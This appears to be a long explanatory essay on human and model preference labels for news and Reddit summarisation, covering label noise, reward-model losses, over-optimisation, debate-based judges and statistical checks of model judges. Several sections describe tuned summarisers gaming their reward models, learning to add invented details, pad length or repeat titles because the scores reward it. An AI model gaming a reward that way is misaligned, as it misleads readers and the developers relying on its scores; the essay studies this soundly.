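Labellers sometimes prefer model-written summaries to reference summaries. For *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026), workers on Mechanical Turk ranked five summaries of each of 50 CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reference ranked last overall, below four summaries from BART that were each chosen from its drafts by a different method.

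| Average rating out of 5 | Reference | Machine summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 4.57 | 4.74 to 4.87 |
| Informativeness | 3.32 | 3.99 to 4.31 |
| Fluency | 3.87 | 4.66 to 4.73 |

The workers were lightly screened, with as few as 50 approved tasks. The study also overstates how well they agreed. Three workers ranked each set of summaries, but the researchers kept only the pair that agreed best for each article. The average rank correlation for those pairs was 0.70. If three people ranked five summaries at random, this method would give around 0.35, while averaging all three pairs would give 0.

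Still, the result is easy to believe, since OpenAI had already found faults in references from the same collection. Soetedjo and colleagues also attribute it to the poor quality of the references. The largest gaps are in informativeness and fluency, where one would expect a news site's highlights to do badly.

Whether this makes the references wrong depends on what they are used for. They fail as an estimate of what readers like, but they are by definition a correct record of how a news site's editors wrote their highlights, and a model meant to reproduce those highlights should imitate them. They are the wrong standard for a good summary in general, because the editors never set out to write one.

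### Whose preferences count

If a label estimates a group's preference, somebody has to choose the group. Stiennon and colleagues treated summaries as an easy case, although their labellers picked the same news summary only 67% of the time. For more contested tasks, where people might disagree about how a model should behave, they wrote that researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard. They recommended that people from the groups the technology affects help define good behaviour, and that developers hire them as labellers.

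Summaries can be contested in this way too. Say the library has 1,000 borrowers. For 700 of them, the main question is where to return books, and 80% of this group prefer Summary A. The other 300 are waiting for the building to reopen, perhaps because they study there, and only 10% of them prefer a summary that gets the date wrong. Overall, 59% of borrowers prefer A:

0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59

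If the researcher recruits half of her labellers from each group, support for A falls to 45% and B wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. Weighting the answers by group size would restore the 59%, but the label A would still be wrong for nine out of ten of the people waiting to use the building.

If three borrowers are picked at random to label each pair, they include nobody from the smaller group 34% of the time, and that group has a majority of two or more only 22% of the time. Adding labellers makes the estimate of the overall majority's preference more reliable, so the smaller group is outvoted more often.

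Counting how many people prefer each summary also ignores how much each person has at stake. A student who arrives two weeks early because the summary gave the wrong date loses an afternoon, while a borrower who never learns about the Sunday opening can return her books on Monday. The council might reasonably decide that a wrong date disqualifies a summary, whatever most borrowers prefer. The labels would then follow the council's decision, and borrowers who disliked it could complain to the council. Or the council could keep separate labels for the two groups and give each a different summary, which takes little extra work now that a machine does the writing.

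Hiring labellers from the affected groups does little if they have no say in the instructions. If the instructions rank accuracy third, borrowers' labels will reflect that ranking, and a student who cares most about the reopening date will seem to need more training.

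## What label errors do to a summariser trained on them

A summariser trained on preference labels also learns from the mistaken ones. If labellers' mistakes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, though the developer needs more labels to get the same result. If most labellers make the same mistake, such as preferring summaries with a particular flaw, the errors don't cancel out, and the flaw can become more common in the trained summariser's output than it was in the summaries they compared.

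### What one label changes

For each labelled pair, training a reward model lowers a number called the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is a summary's score, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) is the earlier formula for the predicted chance of a choice. The loss is close to zero if that chance was high, and large if it was low.

Suppose a labeller chose Summary A for the library notice, while the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6. The predicted chance of the labeller choosing A is σ(−0.4), or 40%, and the loss is 0.91. A training step raises A's score and lowers B's, each by the step size times 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. With a step size of 0.5, each score moves by 0.30, so A rises to 0.50 and B falls to 0.30. The predicted chance of A is now 55% and the loss is 0.60.

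In practice, a training step changes the reward model's weights rather than the two scores directly, so the scores of other summaries that resemble A also rise. This lets the model score summaries of notices it was never trained on, but it also means that a wrong label affects summaries outside its own pair.

A label pushes a reward model's scores hardest when it contradicts a confident prediction. If the model scores summary B 3 points above summary A, it predicts a 95% chance that B is preferred. A label of B then pushes the scores with a strength of 0.05, while a mistaken label of A pushes them with a strength of 0.95, about 20 times as hard. Each mistaken label therefore disturbs the model more as the model gets better.

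Once the reward model is ready, reinforcement learning tunes the summariser to raise

reward score − β × log(chance of writing this summary now ÷ chance before tuning)

The second term is the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and β sets its strength.

### Random errors

If every careful reader would choose B in a set of pairs, but 20% of the labels are wrong by accident, a reward model trained on enough of these pairs will predict an 80% chance that B is preferred. That corresponds to scoring B 1.39 points higher. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the lead shrinks to 0.41 points, but B still scores higher. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in a small simulation, where the predicted chance settled at one minus the error rate.

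A smaller advantage is harder to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose summaries with a reopening date would win 55% of comparisons if labellers made no mistakes. The table shows how many comparisons are needed for the advantage over 50% to be twice its standard error.

| Labels wrong by accident | Win rate in the labels | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 400 |
| 20% | 53% | About 1,100 |
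| 40% | 51% | 10,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The harm from extra errors rises steeply as they approach half the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, found the same pattern in an experiment at Google. They trained a large reward model on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of new summaries, then corrupted a chosen share of those labels. Finally, they tuned a smaller summariser on the labels with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

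When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the tuned summariser's win rate against the untuned one by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still improved the summaries when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made them worse when 50% were wrong.

Real datasets are hard to place on this scale. Gao and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 40%, but these include every disagreement with a trusted source, such as an expert. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports a rate of 3.6% for one human-labelled dataset and 47.8% for another. The second dataset would be almost worthless for training if all its errors were accidental, but some are probably differences of taste.

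More data makes up for random errors, but the returns diminish quickly. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised their reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons gained a little over 3 points. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, tested a formula in which the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The formula fitted well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and only slightly less well when random errors had reversed 33.6% of the labels. Over that range the number of comparisons grew 500-fold, but the square root of its logarithm grew by only 40%. The study used answers to general questions rather than summaries, and its labels came from a large reward model rather than people.

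Throwing out doubtful labels didn't improve OpenAI's reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others, but the model still did better with them than without them. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

The arithmetic behind the table may explain this, since a label's value for training grows with the square of the labeller's advantage over guessing. A labeller who is right 65% of the time has an advantage of 15 points, and one who is right 85% of the time has 35. Each of the weaker labeller's labels is therefore worth a bit under a fifth as much, but still has some value. This assumes that her mistakes are random. If she always picks the longer summary, her labels could do harm.

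Filtering worked better for Gao and colleagues. When most errors fell on close pairs, keeping only the pairs with at least 80% confidence improved the summariser, even though this removed more than half the data. Filtering didn't help when errors were equally likely on every pair, because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. The researchers calculated confidence from the scores they had defined as true, and developers have nothing that reliable. OpenAI had only its labellers' ratings of their own confidence, which may be why its filter failed.

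### Easy pairs and close calls

A developer can also choose pairs by how well people agreed on them. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from the OpenAI data. One had the highest agreement, another the lowest, the third covered a range, and the fourth was a random sample. In one of the closest pairs, two summaries of a post about a road trip got 11 votes each. In one of the clearest, all 22 votes went to the same summary.

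The set with a range of agreement gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set gave the least accurate. The poor result from the lowest-agreement set is expected, because the label on an 11–11 split is effectively random. The range of agreement probably helped because once a reward model can distinguish a plainly bad summary from a good one, another unanimous pair barely changes it, while a pair that splits people 70 to 30 may still improve it.

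The researchers also compared each model's scores with the *SummEval* experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the best version of each model, with the simplest ROUGE score for comparison.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
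| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The range of agreement was best for coherence and relevance but worse than ROUGE for factual consistency. Someone who mainly cares about wrong numbers would do better with the pairs people agreed on. The random sample had the highest average across the four qualities and takes no effort to select.

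The test pairs were also a random sample, which favoured training sets with a similar mix. When Gooding and Mansoor used the reward models to tune a small summariser, they scored its summaries only with ROUGE. The study therefore gives good reason to keep some contested pairs, but weak evidence that a carefully chosen mix beats a random one.

### A loss that allows for wrong labels

Instead of removing wrong labels, developers can change the loss so that they do less damage. Wang and colleagues propose

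loss = −log[(e^Δ + a) ÷ (e^Δ + 1)]

where Δ is the chosen summary's lead and a is the assumed error rate divided by one minus that rate. With a = 0, this is the ordinary loss. If a developer assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong, a is 0.25. A label that contradicts a 3-point lead then pushes with a strength of 0.12 instead of 0.95, while one that confirms the lead pushes with 0.04 instead of 0.05.

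The researchers tested this on the Reddit comparisons by randomly reversing some labels, on top of any existing errors. A summariser wrote 20 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared that summary with the summariser's default output.

| Labels reversed | Win rate with the ordinary loss | Win rate with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 82.8% |
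| 20% | 76.4% | 83.2% |
| 40% | 69.1% | 77.5% |

These are useful gains for a one-line change, and the method doesn't require knowing which labels are wrong. But it discounts any label that strongly contradicts the reward model, whether the labeller slipped or noticed something most people missed. Expectation maximisation had the same weakness when two skimmers outvoted a careful labeller. Reversing labels at random can't reveal this problem, since random errors don't favour any kind of summary.

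### Errors that labellers share

Suppose 10% of an untuned summariser's drafts contain an invented detail that makes the story neater. Labellers rarely check, and when two summaries are otherwise equal, they choose the one with the invention 73% of the time. The reward model therefore learns to give summaries with such inventions an extra point. If tuning runs to completion, it multiplies the odds of an invented detail by e^(1/β).

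| Strength of the penalty, β | Summaries with an invented detail |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |

OpenAI used a β of 0.05 in its main runs. At that setting, the formula predicts an invented detail in practically every summary, though a real run can stop before it gets that far. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of the one-point bonus more precise. More careful labelling wouldn't help either. If 20% of the labels were also wrong at random, the bonus would be 0.57, and removing those errors would raise it back to 1.

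The usual check on a reward model, which measures how often it agrees with labellers, doesn't catch this kind of error. OpenAI's larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) was trained only on Reddit comparisons, but on news summaries it matched labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labellers matched each other (66.9%). A model that had copied all of the labellers' bad habits would do just as well.

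In a more revealing test, labellers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labellers compared the versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. (An appendix to the same paper gives 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost equal, at 88.6% for people and 89.2% for the reward model.

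The reward model favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people whose labels it was trained on. Longer summaries had usually won in its training data, and length is much easier to detect than good coverage. Some of the error therefore came from the reward model's reliance on length, not from the labels.

Other tests found odder shortcuts. The researchers added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice. A smaller reward model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time, probably because so many other Reddit posts ask for advice. The larger model did so about a quarter of the time. But when the summary was just the post's title, writing the title twice raised the larger model's score in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

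### Too much tuning

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the scores by tuning several summarisers against an earlier reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and having labellers compare the results with the reference summaries. Light tuning produced better summaries. With stronger tuning, people liked the summaries less and less, even as the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

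Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that simple random noise in the scores wouldn't cause such a fall. Suppose a summary's score is its true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A summary that scores 2 points above average will then, on average, be 1 point better than average. Picking high scorers therefore raises average quality by half as much as it raises the average score, and never lowers it. When quality falls, the errors must have some other pattern, such as a bonus for padding that keeps growing as padding is added.

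These researchers, at OpenAI, measured the fall by letting one large reward model play the part of the people. Smaller reward models learned from its labels on responses to general instructions. When a program picked the best of many responses, true quality followed the formula

quality gain = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The values of a and b depend on the reward model. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls to zero when d reaches 5. Training reward models on more comparisons gave higher true quality and less over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance.

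The labels in this experiment contained no errors, because they always followed the large model's scores. Even perfect labels therefore don't prevent over-optimisation. The experiment also can't show the effect of errors that people share, because the large model had learned from people's choices. If those people liked invented details, inventions would count as quality in the experiment. The Google study of wrong labels has the same limitation, and none of the three kinds of error it tested was a bias towards something like length.

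*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that skip the reward model and train directly on labelled pairs. Correcting for length didn't prevent the fall and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

A developer can limit the damage by stopping early. In the OpenAI experiment, a stronger penalty had about the same effect as stopping sooner, and gave no better quality for the same amount of change. The formula that Aouad and colleagues tested implies that d squared should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels justify only slightly more tuning. The safest approach is to have people compare summaries from several stages of tuning and to stop when quality no longer improves. These people need to check the summaries against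 the source, or they will approve the same invented details as the first labellers did.

### Labels from a language model

If human labels contain so many errors, cheaper labels from a model might work just as well. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using the same Reddit task. They trained one summariser on OpenAI's human labels and others on labels from PaLM 2, a Google language model. People then ranked the summaries without knowing which summariser had written each one.

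| Comparison | Win rate | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels against the untuned summariser | 73% | 61% |
| Large model's labels against the untuned summariser | 71% | 59% |
| Small model's labels against the untuned summariser | 68% | 59% |
| Large model's labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |

On this task, people liked summaries from a summariser trained on model-written labels about as much as summaries from one trained on human labels. The model's labels cost an estimated 6 cents per comparison, compared with 67 cents for a person's.

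Summarisers trained on labels of different quality can have equal win rates. On comparisons where people had been confident, the large model matched their choice 78.0% of the time and the small model only 62.7%, yet the summarisers trained on the two models' labels both beat the untuned summariser 59% of the time after the length adjustment. Evidently, this didn't require very accurate labels. Random errors may have averaged out over some 92,000 comparisons, and about half of each summariser's lead came from writing longer summaries, which even a poor labeller can encourage.

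The reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 79.3% of new human choices, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on the large model's labels. This gap made no clear difference to the final summaries. In another test, a simpler labelling prompt produced a more accurate reward model but a worse summariser, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is an unreliable guide to how good the summaries will be.

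The two summarisers may also have made different mistakes. Lee and colleagues noticed that the one trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, while the one trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily miss one. The people who ranked the summaries might have overlooked the same invented details as the original labellers. Mixing the two kinds of label did not improve on human labels alone.

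The researchers still needed people to rank the final summaries, and they compared labelling prompts by how well the model's answers matched a few thousand human choices. In 2026, Wang and colleagues used human comparisons from Reddit data that OpenAI had released six years earlier, while Aouad and colleagues used 300,000 comparisons that all came from a model. Neither study measures how many new human comparisons the large developers still pay for. Lee and colleagues recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in fields such as medicine and law, where a biased label could do real harm.

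## Checking a model judge against human labels

A developer who checks a model judge against human labels can easily misread the result, because the score may measure something other than accuracy and the human labels also contain mistakes.

### Amazon's debate experiment

AWS's post on model debates compares four ways of getting Mistral 7B, a small language model, to decide which of two summaries is more factually consistent. The experiment used ten interview transcripts from the dataset by Tang and colleagues, each with one correct summary and one containing a known error, such as an added fact or a shift in meaning.

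| Method | What the judge saw besides the two summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive judge | Nothing | 0.1 |
| Expert judge | The transcript | 0.4 |
| Consultancy | Three rounds of argument by one model for one summary | 0.5 |
| Debate | Three rounds of argument between two models, one for each summary | 0.7 |

AWS calls the score "factual consistency accuracy", but it measures only whether the judge is consistent. Each test ran twice, with the summaries in opposite positions, and AWS defines the score as the share of transcripts on which the judge chose the same summary both times. The code in the post counts the matches between the two lists of answers and divides by the number of transcripts, without using an answer key, so a judge that picked the false summary every time would score 1.0. Elsewhere, the post mentions averaging the accuracy of two runs, but neither the definition nor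 the code does this.

The General Motors pair shows that this worry is plausible. In the debate that AWS prints, the judge acknowledges that one debater quoted the exact loss, $10.6 billion, but picks the summary with $10 billion because it "captures the essence" of the company's troubles. If the judge did so again after the swap, this wrong answer would count towards the debate method's score. The expert judge, which had only read the transcript, answered correctly in its printed example.

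Three of the four methods also scored oddly low, no better than a judge that tossed a coin, which would match itself about half the time. The naive judge's 0.1 means it changed its choice on nine of the ten transcripts, probably because it kept picking the summary in the same position. The swap also did different things in different methods. In a debate, it changed which model defended which summary, so a judge that always sided with the more persuasive model would have scored zero.

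Ten transcripts is also a very small sample. A score of 7 out of 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%, and 4 out of 10 has one of about 17% to 69%. AWS reports that debate did better in many repeated runs, but repeating the test on the same ten transcripts can't show how debate would do on others.

AWS could have calculated accuracy directly, since it knew which summaries contained errors. Instead, it advises customers to calibrate debates against human preferences, which they can collect with SageMaker Ground Truth. That makes sense for a customer who wants summaries that readers like. It could be counterproductive for checking factual consistency, because a judge that accepts only $10.6 billion would score lower against labels from people who don't mind a rounded figure.

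The post dates from November 2024, according to AWS News Feed (2024), and much stronger judges are now available. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested newer models on code and logic problems and found that debate helped only when the judge was capable enough. Some weaker judges summarised the critic's reasoning without engaging with it. Rebuttals added nothing to the opening arguments. The paper did not test summaries, but its results suggest that the small judge may have made AWS's debates less effective.

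### The highest score a judge can get

Suppose a developer avoids these problems and counts how often the judge's choice matches the human label. Mistaken labels will lower the score of even a perfect judge. The earlier formula for agreement between two labellers works here too, with the judge in place of the second labeller. If 84% of the labels are right and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers', the scores are:

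| Judge's true accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 95% | 81% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 84% | 73% |
| 70% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% |

A judge with the same accuracy as the labellers scores 73%, which looks mediocre to anyone expecting a score near 100%. Errors in the labels also shrink a 10-point gap in true accuracy between two judges to 6.8 points in their scores, and detecting that gap takes about twice as many pairs as it would with perfect labels.

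This makes recent results hard to interpret. The judges in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* matched the crowd's majority 71.5% to 84.2% of the time. If that majority was right 92.5% of the time, the earlier estimate for three of OpenAI's labellers, the judges' true accuracy would range from about 75% to 90%. If the majority was right only 85% of the time, the range would be about 81% to 99%. The best judge's agreement figure is therefore consistent with it being wrong on one pair in ten or on one in a hundred.

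A judge can also agree with labellers more often than they agree with one another. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72% of summary pairs, which implies that each was right about 83% of the time. A judge that agreed with their individual labels on 80% of pairs would be right about 95% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs.

A model judge that agrees with human labels might share the labellers' biases. In the earlier example of labellers who go by which summary reads more smoothly, a judge that always picks the smoother summary matches 83% of the labels, while one that always picks the accurate summary matches only 63%. A developer who wanted factual consistency and relied on these scores would choose the wrong judge.

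If a judge agrees with the labels more often than the labels are right, the judge and the labellers must share some mistakes. Suppose a researcher knows from planted errors that 84% of the labels are right, and the judge matches 90% of all the labels. The judge and the label can both be right on at most 84% of pairs, so they must both be wrong on at least 6%. The researcher couldn't detect this from the agreement rate without an independent estimate of the labels' accuracy.

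### The alternative annotator test

An agreement score has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a model judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge passes if it could replace one of them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each compare the same 100 pairs of summaries. A researcher sets aside Ana's labels and checks, for each pair, whether her label or the judge's agrees more with Ben's and Cleo's.

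| What happened | Pairs | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and the judge made the same choice | 64 | Tie |
| They differed, and Ben and Cleo split | 10 | Tie |
| They differed, and Ben and Cleo both agreed with Ana | 18 | Ana |
| They differed, and Ben and Cleo both agreed with the judge | 8 | The judge |

A tie counts for both sides. The judge did at least as well as Ana on 82% of pairs, and Ana did at least as well as the judge on 92%, so the judge is 10 points behind.

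That doesn't mean it fails. Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test gives it an allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the people were experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The judge beats Ana if its shortfall is significantly smaller than the allowance. Here the standard error of the shortfall is 0.050, so with an allowance of 0.2

t = (0.10 − 0.20) ÷ 0.050 = −2.0

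If the judge were really 20 points behind, a result this good would occur only about 2.5% of the time. The researcher then repeats the comparison with Ben left out and again with Cleo left out, and corrects for running three tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half the people.

If the results for Ben and Cleo are the same as for Ana, the judge beats all three, even though it matched each of them on only 64 pairs and any two of them matched on 74. With an allowance of 0.1, it would have beaten none of them. A pass therefore means little unless the researcher reports the allowance and a reason for choosing it, as Calderon and colleagues recommend.

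The test also uses the group's labels as its standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect score by predicting the majority vote on every item. If Ana, Ben and Cleo all missed that the library summary gave the wrong number of weeks, a judge that caught the error would lose to each of them on that pair.

All six models failed the test on the *SummEval* experts' ratings of news summaries when their prompts contained only the instructions. Two of them passed when the prompt also included four rated examples. Most did well enough on coherence and relevance but not on fluency or consistency with the article. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the failures are poor evidence about the judges available at the end of 2026.

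One result is a reason to use this method cautiously. Alongside the pass mark, the researchers calculated how often each model was at least as close to the other experts as the expert it replaced. Mistral's model scored highest, at 0.62, although its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts'. GPT-4o scored 0.48 with a correlation of 0.54. The researchers attribute this partly to the uneven spread of the ratings. The experts gave nearly every system high marks for fluency, so a model that also gives high marks will be close to them even if it can't tell good summaries from bad ones.

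A judge can also fail because the labellers often disagree with each other. Their disagreement makes the comparison with the remaining labellers noisy, so even a good judge will struggle to pass. In one dataset, three experts compared pairs of chatbot conversations and agreed with each other 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority 68% of the time, but it failed, as did every other model.

The test works best when the same few people label everything. In a SageMaker Ground Truth job, some workers may label only a handful of pairs, too few to compare their labels with a judge's. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to such data. A program repeatedly draws items at random, takes several human answers to each, and replaces one with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement within these mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough.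 Like the original test, this version favours a judge that shares the labellers' mistakes.

### More pairs or more labellers

A researcher with a budget for 1,800 labels could collect three on each of 600 pairs of summaries or one on each of 1,800 pairs. Suppose she wants to know which of two model judges is more accurate, and each labeller is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the others. With single labels, the measured gap in accuracy between the judges would be 50% of its true size. With majority votes of three, which are right 84.4% of the time, it would be 69%, but she would have a third as many pairs.

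Single labels on more pairs distinguish the judges better than majority votes on fewer pairs. To match 1,800 single labels, the researcher would need majority votes on about 950 pairs, which takes nearly 2,900 answers.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice more generally in *Forest vs Tree*. They used five sets of real labels, covering toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive posts and tweets about jobs, to simulate people's answers. They also simulated two models, one that answered as people did and one whose answers differed somewhat from people's. Then they varied the number of answers per item from 1 to 500 and looked for the smallest total number of answers that reliably showed which model was better.

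When the models were scored against the majority vote, one or two answers per item worked best for four of the five datasets. When they were scored on how closely they reproduced the spread of people's answers, the best designs used 40 to 240 answers per item, with totals of 1,000 or less. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) recommends collecting more items to measure agreement with the majority, and more answers per item to capture the range of opinion.

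The second half of that advice needs care. Collecting 1,000 answers at 120 per item covers only eight items, and one of the best designs in the simulation put 240 answers on a single item. This can work in a simulation, where every item comes from the same simple distribution. Real summaries vary in length, subject and kind of error, so eight are too few for choosing a model judge. Pandita and colleagues did not test their designs on newly collected labels, and none of their data involved summaries.

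Other studies disagree about whether it is better to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) also found that as many as 100 answers per item could make results more repeatable. But in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), one rating on each document gave steadier rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which used conversations labelled for emotion, spreading a budget across items did better than concentrating it at all 15 budgets tested.

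Simulations can also underestimate how many labellers are needed when they treat each answer as coming from a new person. Real labellers carry their habits from one item to the next. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of people per item for one measure on the chatbot safety data rose from 40 to 100.

How clearly people prefer one summary matters as well. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the chance of detecting a preference depends on the number of judgements multiplied by the average squared margin. A 70–30 split is 0.20 away from even and a 55–45 split is 0.05 away, so

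100 × 0.20² = 4.0 and 600 × 0.05² = 1.5

A hundred judgements on pairs with clear winners therefore provide more evidence of a difference than 600 on close ones. But a researcher shouldn't simply drop the close pairs if her model judge will be used on pairs like them.

For most checks of a model judge, collecting one label per pair on many pairs is better than collecting several labels per pair on fewer pairs. However, with only one label per pair, nobody can measure how often the labellers agree. Having several labellers judge a small shared pool of pairs, like OpenAI's, makes this possible with a modest amount of extra labelling.

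### Correcting many model judgements with a few human ones

A model judge can be useful even if it is worse than a person. If people label a random sample of the pairs, a researcher can measure the judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's results, a method called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues and lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation.

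Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer system X's summaries to system Y's. A model judge compares 10,000 pairs and picks X on 62% of them. People and the judge then both label a separate random sample of 400 pairs:

| | People chose X | People chose Y |
|---|---|---|
| The judge chose X | 196 | 54 |
| The judge chose Y | 26 | 124 |

On this sample the judge picked X 250 times (62.5%) and people picked X 222 times (55.5%). The judge therefore overstates X's share by 7 points, and the corrected estimate is

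62% − (62.5% − 55.5%) = 55%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate. One part comes from the judge's 10,000 choices and the other from the 400 differences between the judge and the people, which have a variance of 0.195 here. The standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 10,000 + 0.195 ÷ 400) = 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. Using the 400 human labels alone would give 55.5%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Ten thousand extra judgements have therefore bought very little precision, because this judge disagrees with people on a fifth of the pairs. A better judge helps much more, and a worse one does harm:

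| Judge's agreement with people | Standard error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8 points | About 320 |
| 80% | 2.3 points | About 480 |
| 95% | 1.2 points | About 1,700 |

If the judge agrees with the human labels 70% of the time, the developer would do better to ignore it and use the 400 labels alone. When the two systems are closely matched, the judge helps only if agreement is above around 75%. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other less often than that, so on summaries like theirs, a judge would not help even if it agreed with a labeller as often as another labeller did.

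A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the judge's answers less weight when they predict people's answers poorly. With the 80% judge in the example, it would lower the standard error to about 2.0 points, the same as using about 600 human labels alone.

The sample must be random. If people labelled only the pairs that were difficult for the judge, the 7-point correction would be wrong for the rest. Many developers choose pairs as they go, for instance by collecting more votes on systems that are close together, and the basic method doesn't allow for this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to this case.

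Small samples can work reasonably well. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank models on exam questions with 5% of the answers labelled, and the margins of error included the truth roughly nine times out of ten. The exam questions had known correct answers, which preference comparisons lack.

Some of the gain credited to the correction may come from better sampling. Researchers can group the pairs by the judge's scores and have people label a number from each group in proportion to its size. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) uses the human average from such a sample as its point of comparison. With this kind of sample, the scores help further only if they still predict people's answers within each group.

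A few human labels can also improve the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small number of them to adjust a model's ratings statistically, which made the ratings more accurate. Ordinary logistic regression also beat the raw ratings. Adding examples to the prompt worked poorly in that paper, although it had turned failures into passes on the *SummEval* ratings. Developers will probably have to try both adjusting the ratings and adding examples.

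Prediction-powered inference corrects only for the difference between the judge and the labellers. If the labellers miss an invented detail, their error carries over into the corrected estimate, and a judge that catches the detail is counted as biased. In the example, 55% is the share of pairs on which these labellers would choose X, whether or not X is the more accurate system.

### When the human labels train the model they check

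Automated data labelling in SageMaker Ground Truth has the same problem, because the same workers produce the labels that train the model and the labels that check it. The service trains the model on some of the first human labels. It uses the rest, called the validation set, to find the confidence level at which the model should reach the required 95% match, which customers can't change. In jobs of fewer than 5,000 items, the validation set is a fifth of the data.

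According to AWS, this figure means accuracy "when compared to the labels that human labelers would provide". The comparison would be harmless if the human labels were always right. If 84% of them are right and the model's departures from them are random, the automated labels are right about 81% of the time:

0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.806

In practice the service would probably not automate such pairs. If labellers make random mistakes on 16% of pairs, and every pair is equally likely to be affected, no model can match more than 84% of the validation labels. That is below the required 95%, so people would have to label everything. The model can reach 95% only on pairs where the human label is highly predictable. Some of these pairs are easy, such as a good summary next to one about the wrong article. Others are predictable because the labellers share a habit. For example, if they nearly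 always choose the longer summary when the lengths differ a lot, a model that learns to pick the longer summary will pass the 95% check on those pairs.

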